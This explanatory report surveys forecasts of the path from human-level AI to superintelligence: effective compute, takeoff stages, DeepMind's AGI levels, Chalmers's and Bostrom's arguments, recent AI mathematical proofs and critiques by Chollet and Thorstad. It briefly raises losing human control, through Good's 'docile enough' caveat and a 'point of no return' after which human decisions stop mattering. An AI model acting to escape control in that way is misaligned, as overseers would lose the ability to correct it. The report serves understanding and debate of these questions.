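# Forecasting the path from human-level AI to superintelligence, and the stages to expect on the way

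## What is being forecast, and in what stages

Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that would be much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Forecasters usually start from human-level AI, which would do virtually every cognitive task about as well as a skilled person. They ask how AI might get from human level to superintelligence, and how long that would take. The statistician I. J. Good first argued about sixty years ago that it could happen quickly.

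Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones. The first would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition quoted by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. According to Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects old predictions, Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. Nobody did, but his argument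 for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on when the first one is built.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good's argument implicitly requires the process to repeat, with a first AI creating a second, the second a third, and so on. Good's premises don't specify how large each improvement is or how long each round takes. If the next improvement is harder for each new machine to make, progress could become very slow. Forecasters now use the term recursive self-improvement for AI doing the work of building better AI. Ord applies it broadly, whether humans still do almost all of the work or none of it, and whether the gains accelerate rapidly or soon die out. By that definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun, and the open question is how far it will go.

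### Compute, software progress and effective compute

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI, run it and test research ideas. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists compute, algorithms and data as three inputs to AI progress. Forecasters often group algorithms and data together as software, so software progress means getting more capability from the same compute, or the same capability from less compute.

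The second version puts hardware and software on one scale. Suppose a developer trained a model last year with 100 units of compute, and better methods now reach the same ability with 25, so software has become four times as efficient. If the developer uses 500 units to train this year's model, it should be about as good as a model trained with 2,000 units using last year's methods. Those 2,000 units are the new model's effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as the efficiency gain multiplied by the training compute. In this example, effective compute grew twentyfold in a year, while training compute grew fivefold.

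Real growth rates are of this order. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models (the most advanced at a given time) at five times a year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows two to six times a year. Together these figures imply that effective compute grows ten to thirty times a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a deliberately conservative figure of ten. Its compute figure combines growth of about 1.5 times a year in the compute a dollar buys with growth of about 2.5 times a year in hardware investment.

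The software half is much less certain than the hardware half. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of nine times a year for models at the frontier of algorithmic quality, with a range from 3 to 40. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) points out that some innovations help mainly in large models, so part of what looks like progress from new ideas may come from growing budgets, and the measured rate depends heavily on which older model serves as the reference. Nobody can calculate effective compute without first choosing a measure of ability, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) notes, and a different measure may give a different answer.

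### Exponential and faster-than-exponential growth

Growth is exponential if the doubling time stays constant, whether that time is a month or a decade. A quantity that grows tenfold a year, for example, doubles about every 3.6 months. Exponential growth isn't enough for an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, which requires AI progress to accelerate until years of advances fit into months or less. The table follows four imaginary quantities that each take 12 months to double for the first time.

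| Pattern | Months to reach 2× | 4× | 8× | 16× | 32× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% longer than the last | 12 | 26 | 44 | 64 | 89 |
| Every doubling takes 12 months (exponential) | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 | 60 |
| Doublings take 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 ... months | 12 | 18 | 22 | 25 | 27 |
| Each doubling takes 30% less time than the last | 12 | 20 | 26 | 30 | 33 |

The last two rows both show faster-than-exponential growth, but only one reaches infinity at a finite date. When each doubling takes 30% less time than the one before, the total time never exceeds 40 months, however many doublings there are, so the curve goes to infinity at month 40. This is called hyperbolic growth. In the third row the doublings also get shorter, but their total time has no upper limit, so the curve never goes to infinity at a particular date. Ord criticises the usual models of recursive self-improvement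 for leaving out this intermediate kind of growth. They make the speed of progress proportional to current ability raised to some power, which gives exponential growth if the power is 1 and hyperbolic growth if it is higher.

No real quantity becomes infinite, so Ord reads the infinity as a sign that some factor missing from the model must come to dominate before that date. One candidate is the generation time, which is how long one round of AI improving AI takes. Growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, but training a model or running an experiment always takes some time.

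"AI progress is exponential" also means little unless the speaker says which quantity is growing. In the model behind *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to an index of AI ability, so steady linear progress on the index corresponds to exponential growth in effective compute.

### When it arrives, how long it takes, and when the world changes

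A forecast such as "superintelligence in the 2030s" combines answers to three separate questions. The first is when human-level AI will arrive, which people in the field discuss as "timelines". The second is how long the takeoff, the passage from there to superintelligence, will last. A takeoff is fast if it lasts about a year or less and slow if it lasts several years or decades. The third is when life outside the AI companies will change as a result.

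People can combine these answers in different ways. Someone may expect human-level AI late and the takeoff fast, perhaps because so much compute will have accumulated by then. Someone else may expect both soon and still think that hospitals, courts and building sites will need decades to change. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists six things that people mean when they say how much time is left, including the development of an AI with a particular ability, a visible impact in the physical world, and a "point of no return" after which human decisions no longer affect the outcome.

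A forecast date can also depend on an unstated assumption. The AI Futures Model, one of the main quantitative forecasts, did not make clear until August 2026 whether its dates allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down. Some of its forecasters had explicitly assumed no slowdown, while its documentation implied the reverse. Its dates now assume development as fast as is technically feasible, so a reader who expects regulation to slow AI down would need to add time to them.

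### Five stages from coding to superintelligence

The most detailed set of stages comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The group defines most of these stages by a hypothetical choice between people and AI, at the level of a company or an economy.

An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also gives a quantitative definition. An AI qualifies if it could replace all the human programmers at a present-day company, using 5% of the company's compute, and the work would go as fast as it would with those programmers and no AI.

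Older forecasts used a harder test. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) dated events from the arrival of a "superhuman coder". This test required the company to be able to run, on the same 5% of compute, thirty times as many AI agents as it had human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best programmer. An AI could pass the newer test but fail this one because it was too slow or expensive, so dates based on the two tests are not directly comparable.

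AI research requires both coding and what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing a direction, picking the experiments worth running and learning from the results. A superhuman AI researcher has both. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places this stage roughly where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than have a team of the world's best researchers with no AI. The quantitative definition requires the AI to pass the automated-coder test and, using 1% of the company's compute, to show as much research taste as a staff made up entirely of researchers as good as the company's best. This stage matters most for Good's argument because the loop can now run without people.

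The next stage is the superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over the best human researcher in the company must be twice that person's lead over the median researcher. The AI Futures Project measures these leads in standard deviations, a common measure of spread in a population. If the best researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, the AI must be 9 above it, 3 to match the best researcher and 6 more to double that researcher's lead. On a bell curve, about one person in nine billion billion would be that far above the median, and that is many times more people than have ever lived. The definition is exact enough to use in a computer model, but nobody could check whether an AI meets it by comparing the AI with an actual person.

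The stages so far concern only AI research. Top-expert-dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it can automate all white-collar work. Under the operational definition, the AI must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation with the resources of a large technology company. Because there may be too little compute to automate all these jobs at once, it only has to be able to automate any tenth of them using half of the country's AI compute.

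Superintelligence requires the doubled lead across that whole range of jobs, so the AI must be twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional. A tiny profession full of brilliant people would set a different standard from a large and mixed one, so the AI Futures Project defines the "median professional" as the middle person among everyone who sat the SAT, the American college admission test, if all of them had trained for the job.

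This scheme has no separate milestone for human-level AI. Human-level AI must come no later than top-expert-dominating AI, which exceeds it by definition. The AI Futures Project often measures takeoff from the automated coder to superintelligence, so someone who measured from human-level AI could report a shorter takeoff for the same sequence of events.

### Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, all then at Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of scale that leaves out AI research. Their paper, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), grades AI by skill and breadth. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the most common name for AI of roughly human ability. Skill means performance compared with adults who have the skill in question, so an AI's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate people. Breadth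 is either narrow or general. A general system earns a level by reaching the threshold on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Threshold | Narrow AI at this level | Definitions of AGI that fit here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI |
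| 2 Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | Legg: a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do |
| 3 Expert | 90th percentile | Grammar checkers, image generators | |
| 4 Virtuoso | 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | OpenAI's charter: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work |
| 5 Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structures) | |

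The two schemes define superintelligence differently. Morris and colleagues apply the term to any general system that outperforms every human, however narrow the margin. The AI Futures Project would call an AI that only just beats the top experts a top-expert-dominating AI, with most of the progress to superintelligence still to come. Someone using the first scale could therefore announce superintelligence well before someone using the second.

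They also suit different purposes. The levels describe an AI's abilities across fields, which is useful to a regulator or an employer, but they don't indicate when AI research itself should speed up. The stages from automated coder to superintelligent AI researcher track the ability that drives that speedup, but cover little of what an AI can do in medicine or law. IBTimes UK's *The Last AI Built by Humans* (2026) reports that a Chinese group has proposed five stages that track only progress towards recursively self-improving AI.

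Critics have found gaps in the levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel find "narrow" and "general" too coarse and want five degrees of breadth. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the scheme with making breadth explicit, but says it has no fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests. Google DeepMind's paper concedes part of this. It offers no test of its own and does not specify what share of tasks counts as "most", beyond a guess that it will be very high but below 100%.

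### Why the same facts give different dates for "AGI"

A forecast is worth making only if people can later tell whether it came true, so each stage being forecast needs an agreed test, preferably one that somebody could run. When Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define the term more precisely before giving the prediction a probability. For the same reason, the AI Futures Project has largely stopped using the word "AGI", except to refer loosely to the whole set of stages.

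Three forecasters can agree on every event to come and still give different dates for AGI, because they define it differently. They might all expect an AI to take over all AI research at one company in year 1, and its successor to be able to do any desk job as well as a good professional in year 3. They might also agree that AI will actually do most desk work only in year 9, after lawsuits, new rules and reorganisation. The forecaster who defines AGI as a machine that can build its own successor says year 1, the one who follows Legg says year 3, and the one who means the replacement of workers says year 9. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" supports year 3, because it holds that a definition should concern what a system can do, not where people have put it to use. Otherwise the date of AGI would depend on legislation and public opinion as much as on technology.

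Definitions of AGI differ by more than this. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects a sample. One describes AGI as flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's. Another requires AI to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans, which is close to what other people call superintelligence. These differences affect survey results. In 2023, AI academics gave a median date of 2047 or 2116, depending on the wording.

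Even a careful definition can be hard to apply. Morris and colleagues suggest showing that a system has not reached a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. If testers keep inventing new tasks and the system keeps passing most of them, the remaining failures eventually become too odd to matter in practice. Tests of this kind barely exist. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, finds that current tests miss much of the breadth of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people.

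### Uneven ability

All these definitions are harder to use because AI improves faster at some tasks than others. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots "competent" at short essays and simple coding, but only "emerging" at mathematics and at getting facts right, and so "emerging" overall. Performance has changed since then but is still uneven. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering.

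The pattern can be extreme in narrow systems. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists and does nothing else. A general system can do almost as well on its best tasks and still earn a low level, because the rating depends on how it does on most tasks. A system can also be capable of more than people get out of it. Morris and colleagues thought the image generator DALL-E 2 was expert in principle but perhaps only competent in practice, because most users could not write the instructions that produced its best work.

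Because AI's abilities are uneven, the stages can overlap or arrive together. Programming is part of AI research, so a superhuman coder cannot arrive later than a superhuman AI researcher, but the first superhuman coder could already be a superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave that a 15% chance, mainly because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find hard is often easy for machines and vice versa. This makes it difficult to guess which skill AI will master last. For a similar reason, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, distinguishes the arrival of AI as good as the best humans at AI research from the arrival of AI as good as the best experts in every field.

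AI reaches human level, then, only when it does its worst cognitive tasks as well as a skilled person. By that time, it will probably be far better than people at its best ones. The feedback that Good described requires only the skills of AI research, so an AI that excelled at those but was still poor at negotiating a contract or teaching a class could start the acceleration before AI reached human level in this sense.

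## Whether AI can go far beyond the human level

Good's argument works only if intelligence can go well beyond the human level. If people were already close to the maximum, a machine that could design better machines would soon run out of improvements to make. For decades, the case that much higher intelligence is possible rested on philosophical argument and on comparisons between brains and chips. Contests and mathematics now provide direct evidence as well.

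### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher of mind David Chalmers (2010) restated Good's paragraph as a series of premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, a lower bar than this report sets for human-level AI. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is about as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse.

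1. There will be AI, within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within further decades.

Chalmers concludes that there will be superintelligence, but every step of his argument assumes that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war, a ban or a simple lack of interest could stop them. The argument therefore leaves open whether people will let development continue.

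Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. First, the brain is a physical machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, which suggests that engineers, who can plan ahead, could do it much faster. Some philosophers object that a simulated brain would lack understanding or consciousness. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a system with superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. In 2010 he said that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he gave it a better than even chance of arriving before 2100.

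The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't get more intelligent children by improving how they conceive them. Brain simulation isn't extendible either, because a more accurate simulation is still a simulation of the same brain. Machine learning, which produced all of today's leading systems, looks extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. To reject the premise, someone would have to argue that human intelligence is at a limit, or at a local peak with no easy path upwards, or that people's ability to create intelligence happens to stop at exactly their own level. Chalmers finds none of these very plausible but doesn't claim to have refuted them.

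The third premise contains Good's feedback loop. The first AI that is more intelligent than its creator exceeds it by some amount, δ. If that AI can build a successor at least δ more intelligent than itself, and each successor can do the same, then enough repetitions lead to superintelligence. This argument assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis.

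A small change in this assumption makes a large difference. Suppose each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last. After 49 generations, intelligence has increased more than a hundredfold, which is one threshold Chalmers suggests for superintelligence. But suppose the first gain is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, which is his example of how the thesis might fail. The total gain then never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow. Both sequences begin with the same 10% gain, so an observer who saw one AI build a slightly better successor could not tell which sequence had started.

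The thesis could also fail because more intelligent systems need not be better designers. However, Chalmers only needs it to hold for one kind of system over a limited number of generations. His main evidence is that fairly small differences in ability between people, such as between Alan Turing and an average person, lead to enormous differences in what they design. That makes a first step plausible, but comparing two humans gives little evidence about machines many generations later.

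### Speed, numbers and quality

Chalmers treats intelligence as a single quantity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) instead distinguishes three ways for a system to exceed people, and Katja Grace summarised them in a reading guide, *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing group. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice at any speed, much as people can do things that a chimpanzee couldn't do even with more time.

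Bostrom's example of a much faster mind is a simulated brain on fast hardware. The blog post *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes his calculation that a mind running ten thousand times faster than a biological brain could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

Speed and numbers are not interchangeable. In Grace's example of looking up a fact online, a person who worked ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. A group also has to divide the work and spend time communicating. Bostrom nevertheless thinks each form could lead to the others, because a fast enough or large enough group of researchers could work out how to build a higher-quality mind.

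He expected machines to surpass people in all these ways because of their advantages in hardware, such as faster components, and in software, such as easy copying. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints his comparison, and the table gives its main figures.

| | Human brain | Digital system |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of one element | About 200 cycles a second | About 2 billion cycles a second |
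| Speed of internal signals | At most 120 metres a second | Up to 300 million metres a second |
| Largest size at which a signal can cross and return in 10 milliseconds | 0.11 cubic metres | 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, the size of a dwarf planet |
| Making another one | About twenty years of growth and teaching | Copying a file |
| Passing on a skill | Training and practice | Exchanging data between compatible copies |

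The first row overstates the advantage in thinking speed. A neuron does far more in one cycle than a transistor, and a language model performs billions of operations for every word it writes. The ability to copy an AI is probably the more important difference. A good surgeon or physicist takes decades to train, and the skill is lost when the person dies. Once a company has trained one expert AI, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. Bostrom imagines a billion copies that synchronise their memories every hour, so that each knows what all the others have learned.

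Physics limits how far AI can go, but the limits look distant. Conventional computing needs at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules to erase one bit of information at room temperature. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, which at that minimum is enough for 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Joseph Carlsmith, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), judged that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second are more likely than not enough to match the brain. Even if each operation requires several thousand erasures, ideal hardware could do about a thousand times as much as the brain on the same power. A 100-megawatt data centre also draws as much power as five million brains. Today's chips use far more energy than the minimum, so these figures show how much improvement is physically possible but not how soon anyone could achieve it.

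On some tasks, even a superintelligence could do little or no better than humans. No intelligence can beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, and none can accurately forecast the weather for a particular day next year, because small errors in measuring today's weather grow too large by then. A superintelligence would far outperform humans only on tasks where better thinking can still improve the result.

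### How many researchers one company could run

Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence can now be illustrated with AI models instead of simulated brains. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimated how large a workforce one AI company could run if its models were as good at AI research as human experts. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

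Language models read and write text in tokens, which average a little less than a word. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues take as the equivalent of one researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by this average gives enough tokens for the work of 20 million researchers. The token count per working day could be ten times too low or too high, so the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers the leading companies currently employ.

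The most important assumption behind the estimate, by Chan and colleagues, is that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's models. If it cost a hundred times as much, the central figure would fall to 200,000. The estimate also requires the company to take all this capacity away from its paying customers. The token count comes from models that were not yet expert researchers, so it is only a rough guide to how much an expert AI would need to read, write and reconsider in a day's work.

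By the same figures, a model that generates 100 tokens a second needs about 83 minutes to produce 5 × 10⁵ tokens, so it would finish a day's work roughly six times as fast as a person. This is far less than the ten-millionfold difference in speed between neurons and transistors. At present, AI's advantage lies much more in numbers than in speed.

Twenty million AI researchers would not make 20 million times the progress of one. Copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots, and researchers who work in parallel often duplicate one another's work. PhilGoetz, a commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, pointed out that Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still produced Newton. He estimated that significant advances per scientist fell a thousandfold or more between 1800 and 2000. Another commenter replied that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. On either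 account, scientific progress has grown much more slowly than the number of scientists, and the same could happen as AI researchers are added.

### Where AI has already passed the best people

Games offer the longest record. In 1967 Mac Hack, an MIT program, began to play in human chess tournaments at the level of an ordinary amateur. Thirty years later Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Go programs also took about thirty years to get from amateur to champion level. They could play like weak amateurs by the late 1980s, and in 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. In 2017 DeepMind trained a new version, AlphaGo Zero, purely by having it play against itself. In three days it went from making random moves to winning 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

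The thirty years measure how long people took to find good methods, while the three days measure how long a good method took to run. Neither figure would transfer directly to AI research. In both games, programs passed the level of the human champion and kept improving, which counts against the idea that human ability is at a natural limit. But people made those improvements, so the games don't test Chalmers's third premise.

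More recently, AI has reached the top in academic contests. At the 2025 final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, the leading programming competition for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants, all school pupils, also had perfect scores. A contest with a maximum score can't measure how far above the winners an AI is, and someone already knows how to solve every problem in it.

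Open problems have no such ceiling, and AI's record on them changed within about a year. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians had tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems by May 2025. AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36. One of the mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano, thought an expert in the area might have obtained any one of these results in a few months.

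In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that a smooth flow can develop a point where the speed becomes infinite. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, exchanging almost 5 million messages. The computing cost several million dollars, or a few dollars per agent for each hour of work. The workforce in Chan and colleagues' central estimate is about 2,000 times the size of that team.

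People still contributed a great deal. The agents relied heavily on a strategy that two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed over several years. OpenAI chose the problem after hearing rumours that rivals had solved a similar one.

The Riemann hypothesis followed in November. It dates from 1859 and concerns how closely the count of prime numbers follows a smooth formula, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. In August an Anthropic employee had asked an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model, to attempt it. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed but made progress on a related question, raising the share of the relevant points known to obey the hypothesis from about 42% to 67%. Three months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician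 at Anthropic, published a full proof that he had found "working with Claude", as quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026).

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers had put the statement of the hypothesis in a separate file, used two independent tools to confirm that the code proves exactly that statement, and run the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages.

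The Riemann and Navier–Stokes proofs support different conclusions about AI's ability. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and the hundreds of smaller results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof shows what an expert and an AI can do together, while Navier–Stokes and the October results are better evidence of what AI can do with little help. Mathematicians had solved neither of the two big problems without AI, and the Riemann Hypothesis had been open for 167 years. That puts AI above the best people at some of the hardest work in mathematics, though not yet at all of it.

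### How far success in checkable fields carries over

Williams asks whether the Riemann proof is an early warning of dangerously advanced AI in general. The answer depends on why AI became so good at mathematics. Part of the reason is a training method that suits fields where results can be checked quickly and reliably. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks which ones succeeded, and training makes attempts like those more likely. This method needs no human examples, so human ability doesn't cap what the model can learn. AlphaGo Zero learned the same way, with the rules of Go as the check.

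Most work has no such check. A business strategy may take five years to fail, and nobody can rerun those years with a different strategy. Chan and colleagues consider it an open question how widely the method generalises. They expect it to suit AI research fairly well, because an AI agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result, whereas biology may have to rely on slower, noisier and more expensive experiments. AI could therefore become superhuman in mathematics and computer security long before it becomes superhuman in general.

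There is some evidence that AI can do well at tasks whose results can't be strictly checked. Chan and colleagues report that in some settings AI is better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work, which is part of what the AI Futures Project means by research taste. But they also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Debugging is easy to check, so AI doesn't always succeed at tasks with checkable results.

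In a second version of his argument, Chalmers replaces "intelligence" with two abilities, G and H. G is an ability that amplifies itself, perhaps programming, so that systems with more of it can build systems with more still. H is an ability that people care about, such as doing science. An explosion in G leads to one in H only if large enough gains in G always produce gains in H. Chalmers thinks this is more plausible for science than for happiness, and expects that a measure of intelligence might correlate well with calculation and less well with wisdom. The correlation can also be indirect, since a system that was excellent at programming but poor at medicine might still be able to build a different system that was good at medicine.

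People would also find superhuman ability harder to recognise where checks are weak. As Torres points out, the Lean checks establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true but not why, and mathematicians accepted a proof that none of them yet understood. A superhuman recommendation on economic policy would have no comparable check, so economists who couldn't follow the reasoning would have little basis for telling it apart from a persuasive mistake.

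### Chollet: intelligence depends on its environment

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued against the idea of runaway AI progress in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). In Chollet's view, intelligence is the fit between a brain, a body, an environment and a culture, rather than a quantity inside the brain that someone can turn up. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. People with exceptionally high IQs mostly lead unexceptional lives, because their circumstances limit them as much as their brains do. No single brain has ever designed anything more intelligent than itself; inventions come from a civilisation of billions of people with books, tools and institutions. Chollet therefore expects that an AI with a better "brain" would soon be limited by its surroundings, just as a clever person is.

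The strongest evidence on the other side comes from comparing humans with other apes. Chimpanzees raised in human homes, in much the same surroundings as a child, don't learn to read. Bostrom makes the related point that fairly small differences in brain size and wiring between people and other apes have led to vast differences in what they have achieved. Surroundings greatly affect what a given brain can do, but that doesn't mean a better brain in the same surroundings would gain little.

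Chollet's point about civilisation applies much more to a lone AI than to the AI that companies now run. Language models start with a large part of what civilisation has written down and use its software. They can also work in groups. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem divided up the work and shared results, a small version of the process that Chollet says produces inventions. If millions of copies can share what they learn, a whole research community of machines could improve together.

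The objection still implies a limit on pace. Mathematics and programming can be done entirely inside a computer, so AI can gain experience in them as fast as the chips allow. An AI that studies ageing or builds bridges has to wait for cells to grow or concrete to set. Chollet's argument is therefore much stronger against sudden superintelligence in every field than against superhuman AI mathematicians or programmers, which have in part arrived since he wrote.

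### Thorstad: harder research and limits to growth

Chollet also remarked that science progresses at a roughly steady rate although the number of scientists grows exponentially. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024), Thorstad develops this kind of doubt into the most thorough philosophical reply to Chalmers and Bostrom. He disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. His central objection is that this requires a kind of growth that science gives no reason to expect.

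Good ideas tend to get harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that keeping up the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Growth that depends on hardware also runs into physical limits, since the parts of a transistor cannot shrink below the size of atoms and chips need energy and cooling. And performance often improves less than proportionally with computing power. In chess, each doubling of computing power adds a roughly similar number of rating points, so steady improvement requires exponentially growing resources. Thorstad argues that a claim as bold as an intelligence explosion needs strong evidence, and that arguments like Chalmers's don't provide it.

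Chan and colleagues accept that research gets harder but argue that the workforce would grow too. The number of human researchers rises by a few per cent a year. If AI did all the research, every gain in efficiency would let the same chips run more AI researchers. Chan and colleagues calculate that even at the current pace of efficiency gains, this workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Whether this growth would outweigh the increasing difficulty depends on the returns to research effort, which forecasters can so far estimate only roughly.

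The reply to the argument that AI will hit limits is that how high the limits are matters more than whether they exist. Ord argues that if explosive growth levels off only after many orders of magnitude, a model of that growth may be accurate for a short time and still cover an enormous range of ability. The energy calculation for ideal hardware suggests that the limit is high, but it concerns computing power, and nobody knows how much more intelligence that power would produce.

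Thorstad also argues against something narrower than superintelligence. *Against the singularity hypothesis* defines the hypothesis by three components: a quantity, accelerating growth in that quantity, and a resulting discontinuity in human history. Someone could accept all his objections and still expect AI to become much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, after decades of hard and expensive research. The lead over the best human that the AI Futures Project requires for superintelligence may also fall well short of orders of magnitude. Chess programs became far better than any human player, even though they never designed their own successors and their makers faced diminishing returns throughout.

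## Measuring how capable AI is and how fast it improves

Forecasting when AI will reach human level requires knowing how capable it is now and how fast it is improving. Ordinary tests soon stop being useful for this, because new models score close to 100%, and a full score doesn't show how much harder a test they could have passed. Researchers have looked for measures that don't reach their upper limit so quickly, and for evidence from paid work and from inside AI companies. Nearly all of this evidence shows fast improvement, but estimates of how much work AI can now do differ by large factors between measures.

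### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests the abilities and risks of advanced AI, measures ability by the length of task that an AI can complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it paid skilled people to attempt programming and AI research tasks, with extra pay for speed or success. A task's length is the average time that the successful people took. AI models then attempted the same tasks, and for each model METR fitted a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. In simplified form, the curve is:

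chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

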